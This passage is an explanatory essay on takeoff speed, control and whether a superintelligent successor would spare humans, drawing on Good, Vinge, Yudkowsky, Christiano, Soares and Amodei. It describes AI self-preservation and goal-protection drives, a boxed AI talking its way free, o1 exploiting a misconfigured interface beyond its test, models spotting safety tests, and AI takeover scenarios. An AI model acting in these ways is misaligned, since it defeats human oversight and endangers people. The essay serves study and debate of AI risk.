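# Is a controlled, gradual approach to the technological singularity safer than a fast, unmanaged one?

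## What is being compared

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change too fast and too far for humans to predict or direct. In most accounts, it would come about through AI systems becoming good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which do the same in turn. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a runaway rise in capability that results from it is called an intelligence explosion. The outcome would be superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence that took over from humans as the main power shaping the future would be their successor.

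Some people want humanity to go through the technological singularity slowly and check each stage before starting the next. The alternative is to let it happen as fast as competition between companies and states allows. Comparing the safety of the two is complicated because "controlled" and "gradual" are different properties, and writers measure "gradual" in conflicting ways.

### The origins of the idea

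The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

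That condition matters because humans who did not know in advance how to control the machine would depend on its willingness to tell them. In an earlier lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good said that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. Good still favoured hurrying. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the "early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

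Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of machines overtaking humans to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word firmly to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and used the word himself for the point at which greater-than-human minds drive events and existing models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

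Vinge doubted that anyone could control the process. He argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, since a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine, and competition would favour unrestricted ones. He thought people could influence the outcome only by choosing the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters but it may not be clear which push is right. If Vinge was right, a controlled approach is impossible and there is nothing to compare, so much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

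### Measuring a takeoff

The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Good's argument does not settle whether it happens or how long it lasts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from the effort it spends improving its own thinking. He borrowed the symbol *k* from reactor physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. If *k* is below one, each round of improvement yields less than the last and the process fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above one, the result is what he called combustion, in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and people have some chance to react. If *k* is well above one on short timescales, the first system to cross the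 threshold improves itself very quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

Even a gradual takeoff would speed up. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one in which early systems help AI researchers a little, later ones help more, and the last ones do nearly all the research. The final stages therefore take much less time than the first.

The research group AI Impacts compares two common definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, defined it by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth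 of about 19 percent a year, while at 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

The two sets of labels do not match. Suppose the passage to superintelligence takes five years, and world output doubles during the first four. That is slow by Christiano's test but moderate on Bostrom's scale. It would not feel slow to the people living through it, either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a period in which AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, and predicts that consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions would come in rapid succession. A reader who takes "slow takeoff" to mean several decades may be picturing a scenario the speaker does not believe in.

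*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a further difficulty with Christiano's test. AI might improve steadily for years but remain too small a part of the economy to show in the totals until it is close to transformative. Output would then rise quickly even though the technology had improved slowly. A commenter replied with an example. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, human output stays at 1 unit, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 of a unit to 1, which took the total from about 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that would be a full doubling, so this takeoff would just count as slow.

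If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. Total output would have grown only about 12 percent in the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as fast. On this simple model, a takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. The objection still holds for a world in which regulation or slow adoption keeps capable AI out of the economy.

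How fast a takeoff appears also depends on where the count starts. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an estimate now some years old, counts from when AI can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do 100 percent. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, it gives a 50 percent chance that this takes less than three years. The chance falls to about 30 percent when the same range is applied to tasks in AI research alone. Both figures reflect the same forecaster's unchanged beliefs about the future. They differ because AI research would probably be automated early, so its automation would already be well under way by the time AI could do a fifth of the whole economy's tasks.

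When a takeoff starts is separate from how long it lasts. One could begin next year and take thirty years, or begin in 2060 and finish within a week. Researchers disagree about whether one has already begun. The distinction between start and duration matters for policy because a delay can postpone the start without lengthening the takeoff. A ten-year ban on training new frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) would postpone the takeoff. But if the ban led to an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods, capability might jump once the ban ended, and the takeoff could be shorter than it would have been without one. Pacing, the term used in the 2026 debate for deliberately slowing the most advanced development without halting it, is meant to lengthen the takeoff.

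### Speed, jumps and control

Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous when there are no large sudden jumps between one system and the next. Continuous progress can still be extremely fast, and progress with a sudden jump can be slow overall if capability stands still for ten years on either side of the jump. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises a September 2021 debate about continuity, in which Christiano defended a continuous ramp-up against Yudkowsky's view that the arrival of human-level AI would be more like a phase change. Christiano expected that by the time such systems appear, AI will already have had major effects on society and growth, and the world will already look strange.

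Control, a third property, means that people can check each step of development and delay or refuse the next. One way to do this is staging, which divides development into capability levels and requires evidence of safety before each move to a higher level. Writers often infer control from slowness. *The intelligence explosion revisited* argues that people differ more in their ability to solve problems with tools than in raw intelligence, that machines would therefore take a long time to overtake them, and that human organisations could control AI as a result. But a long timetable is not enough for control, because organisations also need to notice what is happening, agree on what to do about it and have the power to stop it.

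Vinge described a route to the singularity that could take decades and still have nobody in charge. He thought people might reach superhuman intelligence through better networks and closer links between humans and computers, as well as through AI. He called this intelligence amplification and observed that work on it was already under way, though its developers mostly did not recognise it as such. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer than building AI, but reported that he could not.

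Fast processes can also be controlled. Yudkowsky describes the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising more than ten-thousandfold before the team shut the reaction down. Bostrom's scale would put a 28-minute process at the fast end.

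Fermi could do this because he understood the physics well enough to predict what each pull would do. It also helped that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same value of *k*, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to control the rods by hand. Whether a process is too fast therefore depends on how quickly the people in charge can notice and respond. Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration and says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy. He adds that an AI with goals of its own might resist being controlled, unlike the uranium bricks.

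In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) mainly contrasted controlled and uncontrolled intelligence explosions. They wrote that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously if people can achieve it. Both cases are explosions, so they differ in control rather than pace. The grid below shows them alongside the slow cases.

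| | Controlled | Unmanaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Developers climb through capability levels over decades and must show evidence of safety at each one | Vinge's intelligence amplification, in which networks and interfaces improve for decades and nobody steers the whole |
| **Fast** | The controlled explosion that Muehlhauser and Salamon hope for, with Fermi's pile as a small physical example | The "hard takeoff" that Yudkowsky describes, in which an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power |

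The question usually compares the top left of this grid with the bottom right, so speed and control change together. If the slow, controlled path turned out safer, that alone would not tell us whether the slowness or the control had made it so, which would matter to a government that can achieve only one of them. Holding one property fixed and varying the other is more informative. For instance, we can ask whether slowing down helps when nobody is in control, or whether people can keep control during a fast takeoff.

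The grid leaves out a second meaning of "control". People might control the process, meaning they can stop it, or they might control the result by giving the AI good goals before it takes off. Yudkowsky said that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad because, in his view, everything depends on the AI's goals. Someone who is confident about those goals has little reason to want the ability to stop the process.

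### Why nobody can test it directly

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past takeoffs to study. A proper test would compare many similar worlds, some with a slow transition and others with a fast one, but there is only one world, and it may go through the transition only once. If the transition went badly, there might be no survivors to learn from it.

Forecasters cannot fill the gap with a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts, that is, past predictions whose outcomes are known and would show whose judgement to trust. They also found that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they agree on definitions. (Language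 models did the primary drafting of that report, under the direction and review of human researchers.)

The existing evidence is indirect. Good and Vinge, for example, reason from assumptions about intelligence and competition, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. With mathematical models, researchers can make the assumptions explicit and see which ones most affect the answer, but they still have to choose the numbers. Plans for staged development show what control would require in practice and where it might fail, but not that anyone would carry them out.

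Historical comparisons are only partial. Yudkowsky draws on human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs, and AI Impacts has searched as far back as 10,000 BC for economic jumps of the kind that Christiano's test rules out. Experiments can show whether a safety method keeps working as models become more capable, up to the strongest model available. Observers can also record how fast AI is improving, what warning signs appear and what happens when developers or governments try to slow it down. The experiments and observations come closest to the question, but they concern systems that people can still switch off and study afterwards.

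## Would a superintelligent successor preserve humans or remove them?

Once a superintelligence had more power than all of humanity combined, human survival would depend on how it used that power. People who expect it to preserve us give several reasons, and the speed of the transition affects some of those reasons much more than others.

### Why a successor might preserve humans

The most direct hope is that developers will build human interests into an AI's aims before it becomes too powerful to correct. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes one current method. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of values and principles and trains its Claude models to follow it in almost every case. The document explains the reasons behind the principles and encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and balanced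 person. Amodei expects this to carry over to new situations better than a list of dos and don'ts, because nobody could write a complete list for a system that millions of people use.

Other people expect greater intelligence to bring better morals. Slavery lost support partly because people examined the arguments for it and found them wrong, and a mind that reasons better than ours might recognize more of our moral mistakes. But a successor that takes morality more seriously than most people do might decide that our existence is one of those mistakes and kill us. Amodei worries that an AI could take moral ideas from its reading to an extreme and decide, for example, that it is justified in exterminating humanity because humans eat animals and have driven some species to extinction.

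An AI that traded with humans would also have a reason to keep its customers and suppliers alive. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* reports an argument for trade by J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI. Hall argues that an AI trying to make itself a world superpower would have to outpace the whole world economy, with its billions of people, natural resources and machinery. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and gain wealth the way most ambitious people do.

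Finally, even if developers fail at everything more ambitious, training might leave an AI that gives human survival a little weight when it chooses between actions. Space is large and people need little, so sparing us might take such a small share of the AI's resources that even a very small weight would be enough.

### AI as humanity's heir

Some writers think AI may rightly replace us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture and outgrow it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it.

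Tomasik also thinks digital intelligence will almost certainly far surpass biological humans if technology keeps advancing. He cites the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, under which a species with even a slight advantage over a competitor will dominate in the long run. But he does not conclude that the result would be good, since an AI that seized control of Earth might achieve remarkable things in science and engineering without respecting human values, including the value of preventing suffering in weaker creatures.

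Even if AI will inevitably replace humans, that doesn't make it right, just as people object to dying early although everyone dies eventually. Moravec's comparison of AIs to children also assumes that they will resemble us. Children resemble their parents through inheritance and upbringing, but an AI will share our values only if its training gives it those values. AIs would therefore need to be aligned to be our heirs in any meaningful sense.

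Even a successful inheritance would not guarantee that any humans survive. An AI civilisation full of friendship, curiosity and beauty could carry on human values with no humans left in it. Humans could also survive while hardly anything they value shapes the future, for example if an AI kept a few thousand people in comfortable captivity and spent the rest of the galaxy on something pointless. Other cases fall in between, such as an AI scanning people's brains and running the copies as software. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) counts this as survival if the people concerned would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise.

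Some of the people most worried about superintelligence would welcome AI successors of the right kind. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to argue for stopping the race to superintelligence. Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, cites a footnote in which they say that life from Earth, including superhuman artificial minds, should eventually fill the stars with "fun and wonder", but that humanity should not rush and kill itself by trying next year. They disagree with enthusiasts for succession largely about whether the AIs that companies could build soon would carry on anything valuable.

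### How an indifferent AI could kill everyone

The main argument for expecting removal applies even to an AI that does not hate people. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and more skill does not by itself lead to different goals. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that has nothing like human passion but fights for every pawn because it is very good at steering games towards a win.

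Anyone who rejects the thesis must hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind that understands what is right will also want to do it. Human experience counts against this, since clever people often break moral rules they fully understand. However, the thesis is only that a superintelligence could have trivial or alien goals. It leaves open how likely AI training is to produce one.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals unless their designers prevented it. They would protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources, because these things help with nearly any goal. An AI that proves theorems could prove more with more computers, and an AI that designs drugs could test more of them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Sienicki and Sienicki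 stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that it does not mean every capable AI must seek power, because whether extra resources help depends on the system and the constraints on it.

Yudkowsky doubts that we can rely on an AI being content with a few solar panels. He argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that modest goals may not stay modest. Just as a lazy person might find it easiest to build tireless servants, an AI with undemanding goals could build a successor with demanding ones.

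He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that training models to solve hard problems makes them persistent. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI reported that its infrastructure remained secure. The episode supports the claim about persistence, but the model was still working on its assigned task, so the test provides little evidence about whether such a system would pursue resources for their own sake or keep collecting them without limit.

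The final step is from acquiring resources to killing people, and there are three routes. Soares describes all of them in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023):

- Humans occupy resources. As Yudkowsky once put it, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The living world also contains energy. Soares points out that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between Earth and the asteroids. It could take both, provided that the energy in the living world exceeded the energy needed to collect it.
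- Humans might build a rival. A species that has just produced one superintelligence could produce another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. Soares expects an AI to find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor everyone, since people would try to get round the monitoring.
- Humans could die as a side effect. If an AI enclosed the Sun to capture its energy, Earth would freeze, even if the AI never touched a single person. Redwood Research mentions industrial growth so intense that it boils the oceans.

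An argument against one of these routes may not apply to the others. Plentiful resources in space make the first less pressing but don't address the second, because people on a tiny patch of land could still build a dangerous computer. Confining and closely watching people would address the second, but people would still freeze if the Sun went dark.

None of this shows that extinction is the only bad outcome or that it would be easy to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from the permanent loss of human influence, which could happen without any attack. People live in many places and can adapt, so a global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. An argument for extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt or survive. This is fairly simple to explain if an AI has already taken control and rebuilt the planet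 for its own purposes, but much harder if the AI is weaker.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some optimists argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky responds by calculating how much solar energy an AI would give up to let Earth keep its sunlight. Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. Dividing the area of Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at that distance shows that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the energy if it left a gap for Earth's light.

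An AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to leave the gap, however small. The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give someone $77, but he still needs a reason, and he does not give it to everyone who would like it. Even if he spent his fortune on $77 purchases chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

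An AI that wanted to keep humanity alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system, because human bodies use little energy. Each runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. But Yudkowsky's argument covers only an AI with no interest in us, and anyone whose argument relies on an AI caring slightly about humans can reject that premise.

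### The land that feeds one person

People who argue that a superintelligence would preserve humans in order to trade with them often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the less productive one needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs from the second, they need only 25 and 45 hours. Humans might likewise have something to sell to a superintelligence that does every job better than they do.

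But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Each has its own land and people and chooses only how to use them. A superintelligence could also take humans' land and use it for something else. It would gain from keeping a person as a trading partner only if that person produced more than the AI could get from the resources that keep them alive.

This condition is demanding. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that feeding one person takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, and that solar panels on the same land would supply 30 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panels would then supply 60 kilowatts, which is 600 times the 100 watts a person's body runs on. So a machine could use hundreds of times as much energy as a person to do the same work, and the AI would still gain by replacing the crops with panels, leaving aside the cost of the panels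 and the machine.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 kilowatts of electricity would sell for about $53,000 a year. World output is around $100 trillion a year, or about $12,500 per person, so the land would earn roughly four times what the average person produces. Some people produce more than $53,000 a year today, but they would lose that advantage once a machine could do their work for less, because the AI would then compare them with the machine.

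Landowners do not cover all their fields with solar panels today, because hungry people will pay a lot for food, governments protect farmland, panels can go elsewhere, and machines cannot yet replace most workers. An AI would face the same conditions at first, and it would also need people to run power stations and build chips. Hall's argument is therefore reasonable for an AI that is still weaker than the world economy, but it becomes less convincing as the AI grows. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with European settlers in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants but often took their land instead.

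Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining ones are there because some people like horses. Once the stronger party no longer benefits from trade, the weaker party's survival depends on whether the stronger one cares about it.

### Whether slight care would be enough

In a reply to Soares, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and complained that Soares's essay did a poor job of explaining why it was not 1 percent. An AI expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but he guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay it by about a month. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by between a billionth and a trillionth.

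A trillionth of world output is about $100 a year. Christiano argues that most human societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including preserving the environment and not killing people they mostly do not care about. Because preserving humans would cost so little, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the value of the extra resources. An AI could form such a preference in many ways, since it would have come from human civilisation and dealt with humans throughout its development. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that all of these would fail.

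Soares replied that his essay was about a truly indifferent AI, and that he had not meant it to argue that AI will be indifferent. He agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by building an improved imitation of humanity, which he does not count as our survival. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might, if they could, redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered, and the result would no longer be the nature they started with. He also thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

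Both agree that sparing humans would take few resources, but they disagree about what an AI's slight preferences would be like. Christiano's argument requires at least one of these preferences to be about actual living people, and to stay that way as the AI becomes able to rearrange the world. Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. People spend money on protecting animals that can do nothing for them, but they spend far more on raising and killing animals for food. A small preference in our favour would not save us if the AI had a stronger one for something that harmed us.

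In notes it describes as speculative and low-effort, Redwood Research estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. It puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at roughly 20 percent. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a lot to it. Several AIs might be racing each other to build industry, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough.

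The notes also allow for deaths during the takeover and for an AI that wants to kill or alter people. Their overall estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI is a 25 percent chance of literal extinction and an average death toll, across the possible outcomes, of about half of all living people.

These results depend heavily on the 85 percent estimate for slight care. Part of that estimate comes from the idea that other beings, such as aliens the AI meets later, might pay it to keep humans alive. One reader accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that training would produce it at only about 1 percent. With 12 percent in place of 85, the chance that slight care exists and is enough drops from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

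Christiano worries more about war between powerful AIs than about indifference, which he does not think is the most likely cause of mass death. A few days' delay would barely matter to an AI civilisation as a whole, but it could make one AI lose the war. He also worries that a weak AI might kill many people to win, because it would have more trouble than a strong one making humans harmless without killing them. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he expects any such war to be short.

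### Does the worry assume a single-minded AI?

In his 2026 essay, Amodei disputes an earlier step in the pessimistic case. He says pessimists expect an AI trained on many different tasks to learn that gaining power helps with all of them, and then to seek power in the world at humanity's expense. He thinks they treat a vague argument about incentives as if it were proof. One of their hidden assumptions, he says, is that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's research has instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from the human writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal.

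Amodei concludes that nobody can show from first principles that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. He still takes it seriously because training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and focused, and some of those will be destructive. An AI might have learned from science fiction that AIs rebel, or might develop something like a paranoid personality. Power-seeking could also be a character trait that the model picked up from stories rather than the result of calculation.

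Amodei's critics at MIRI think he misstated their position. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, the podcaster Liron Shapira and MIRI's Harlan Stewart discuss the charge of "inevitability" as a straw man. On single-mindedness, Yudkowsky answers that the number of goals makes no difference. He had already argued in 2024 that if training gives an AI a hundred uncontrolled goals, a little more energy will probably always help with at least one, and that this is enough to make the AI want all the Sun's output.

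Suppose an AI has a hundred goals, and one planet's worth of resources fully satisfies 99 of them. The hundredth is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Once the AI has satisfied the other 99, it uses all the other resources it can reach to calculate pi. To an outside observer, it would seem obsessed with a single goal.

The example also supports Christiano's position. If one of the 99 modest goals is that living humans should be all right, the AI meets that goal and turns the rest of the galaxy into computers. An AI with many goals is more likely to have an insatiable one, but also more likely to have one that protects us. Amodei's objection therefore weakens the argument that extinction is certain more than the argument that AI would take over.

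Some critics also expect models' mixed motives to disappear as the models become more capable, because they see those motives as a product of the models' limits. Amodei, too, expects AIs to become more coherent over time, because long tasks require coherence. He and his critics extrapolate in different directions from the same models, none of which has yet been in a position to take over.

### When pace matters

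If greater intelligence always led to good morals, slowing down would only postpone the benefits without improving safety, and Good's wish to hurry would be sensible. If every superintelligence ended up indifferent to humans whatever its developers did, slowing down would give people extra years of life but would not change the outcome. The only protection would be never to build one. Yudkowsky comes close to this view about current methods. He believes that today's machine learning cannot make a superintelligence care about us, and he favours an international treaty to shut down all attempts to build one. He still values extra time, because it could be used to find a different method.

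A slower takeoff helps less if humans depend on trade for protection. It lengthens the period in which AI needs human workers and has to respect human laws, but people would have to secure longer-lasting protection before that period ends.

If AIs cared slightly about humans, a slower transition could either raise or lower our chances of survival. In a rushed transition with several rival AIs, even an AI that cared about us might be unable to risk a month's delay to spare us. But Christiano and Redwood Research both expect weaker AIs to kill more people in a takeover, and a slow takeoff would keep AIs at that weaker level for longer.

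Pace matters most if developers can set an AI's aims and check that they have succeeded. More time would let them find a fault while they could still retrain the system or refuse to build the next one. Without a reliable check, they could wait ten years and still not know whether it was safe to go on. Checking is already difficult. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and a misaligned model that did the same might behave well until the testing was over.

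## Why slower progress could be safer

Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time well. They could find faults in weaker systems, use those systems to help make stronger ones safe, give governments time to act, or decide to stop, though each of these can fail.

### Finding faults while people can still correct them

OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems and learn from how they behaved in the real world, so that fewer situations would allow only one chance to get things right. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users does limited harm, and its developers can retrain it, but the same habit could do much more damage in an AI that advises a government or designs its own successor.

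How much a slower pace helps depends on how long repairs take. Suppose developers discover a fault in their newest system and need six months to find its cause and fix it. If they finish a new generation every two months, they will have built three more without the fix by the time it is ready. If they finish one a year, the fix will be ready six months before the next generation is finished. At the faster pace, the repair is also harder, because a fix designed for the first system may not work on one three generations more capable.

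Sienicki and Sienicki call this mismatch control lag and note that it does not prove safeguards will fail. Existing restrictions might already cover the fault. Developers can also hold a new system back until the fix is ready, though that is itself a way of slowing down.

AI might also speed up the fixing. If it made both building and fixing four times as fast, a new generation would arrive about every two weeks and a fix would take six weeks. Developers would still build three generations without the fix, because that number depends only on the ratio between the two times.

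But some parts of a repair are hard to speed up, such as long trials with real users or decisions by regulators. Suppose these take two of the six months, and AI does everything else eight times as fast. The repair then takes two and a half months. If AI also speeds up the yearly schedule eightfold, a new generation arrives every month and a half, so developers who used to have six months to spare now build one generation before the repair is ready. If they kept to one generation a year and used AI only for repairs, they would have nine and a half months to spare. AI that speeds up safety work therefore makes a slow schedule safer, but it cannot protect developers who use all the gains to go faster.

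The example also assumes that somebody notices the fault. If nobody does, years of trial and error could produce systems that only look safe. Companies train away the faults that customers see and complain about, but they don't have the same commercial reason to remove hidden ones. Training on human ratings can make this worse, because it rewards answers that look good to the rater, including those with faults the rater missed. A company in a hurry might also accept a patch that makes a problem rarer and harder to detect, and then build a stronger system on top of it.

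Researchers can also look for problems before anyone complains. They can set up tests that give a model a chance to cheat, and they can develop tools for understanding what happens inside it. Both take time. Someone who expects trial and error to stop helping quite soon could still favour a delay, provided that researchers used it to develop better tools rather than just waiting while companies polished their products.

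### Using each generation to make the next one safe

When progress is continuous, each new AI system is only slightly stronger than the newest one people trust, so the trusted system may be able to help check the new one. OpenAI planned to use AI first to help humans evaluate the work of more complex models, and later to develop new alignment methods. This plan depends on three assumptions: that building a useful assistant is easier than solving alignment outright, that judging research is easier than doing it, and that an assistant can be useful without being dangerous.

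Small steps in capability matter because an AI assistant may not understand a system far more capable than itself. People also need time to check the assistant's work before they rely on it.

One objection is that AI help with alignment research would come too late. Alignment research is much like other AI research, so an AI that could do the hard parts of one could probably do those of the other. AI assistants would therefore become very useful at about the time they could set off an intelligence explosion. They might also be misaligned, and pass on their faults or deliberately build a successor that served their aims.

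But AI gains capability in stages. A system that could do half of all AI research would speed up alignment work before an intelligence explosion, although it would also bring the explosion closer. A company with a comfortable lead could put most of its AI labour into safety, and some safety work may need less computing power than building a stronger model. Researchers would still need to know whether they could trust the AI's safety work, which is why experiments on whether weaker systems can supervise stronger ones matter so much.

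### Giving institutions time to respond

Forethought illustrates the pressure on institutions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

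Rapid technological progress is dangerous because human thought, conversation and learning would not speed up with it, and neither would elections or other fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would simply happen faster. To illustrate the mismatch, Forethought offers a second version of its thought experiment, in which the century's technology arrives at its real pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

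Forethought expects something like this compression because AI research effort is growing quickly. It estimated in 2025 that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier. Together these multiply AI research effort by about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI and human research effort were equal and these trends continued for another year, the total would grow about 13-fold. Research that needs slow or expensive experiments would speed up much less than mathematics or computer science.

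Governments often regulate in response to events, and a slower takeoff leaves them more time between a small accident and a large one. Slower progress also makes it easier to see which projects are approaching dangerous capabilities while there is still time to intervene. But governments might waste the extra time. Each year without a disaster could make warnings seem more alarmist, and laws written early might not fit a world that AI had already changed.

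Forethought thinks AI advisers could help people decide well, but it argues that some preparations, such as agreements to share power, have to be made before the explosion begins because they may not be possible afterwards. A slower pace gives governments more time to make them, but governments could also start now, whatever the pace turns out to be. Forethought does not claim that faster technological progress would be worse overall.

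### Keeping the option to stop

Dividing development into small steps does not by itself make it safer. Suppose developers split one leap, which carries a 41 percent risk of catastrophe, into five steps that each carry an independent 10 percent risk. Their chance of getting through all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so the total risk is still about 41 percent.

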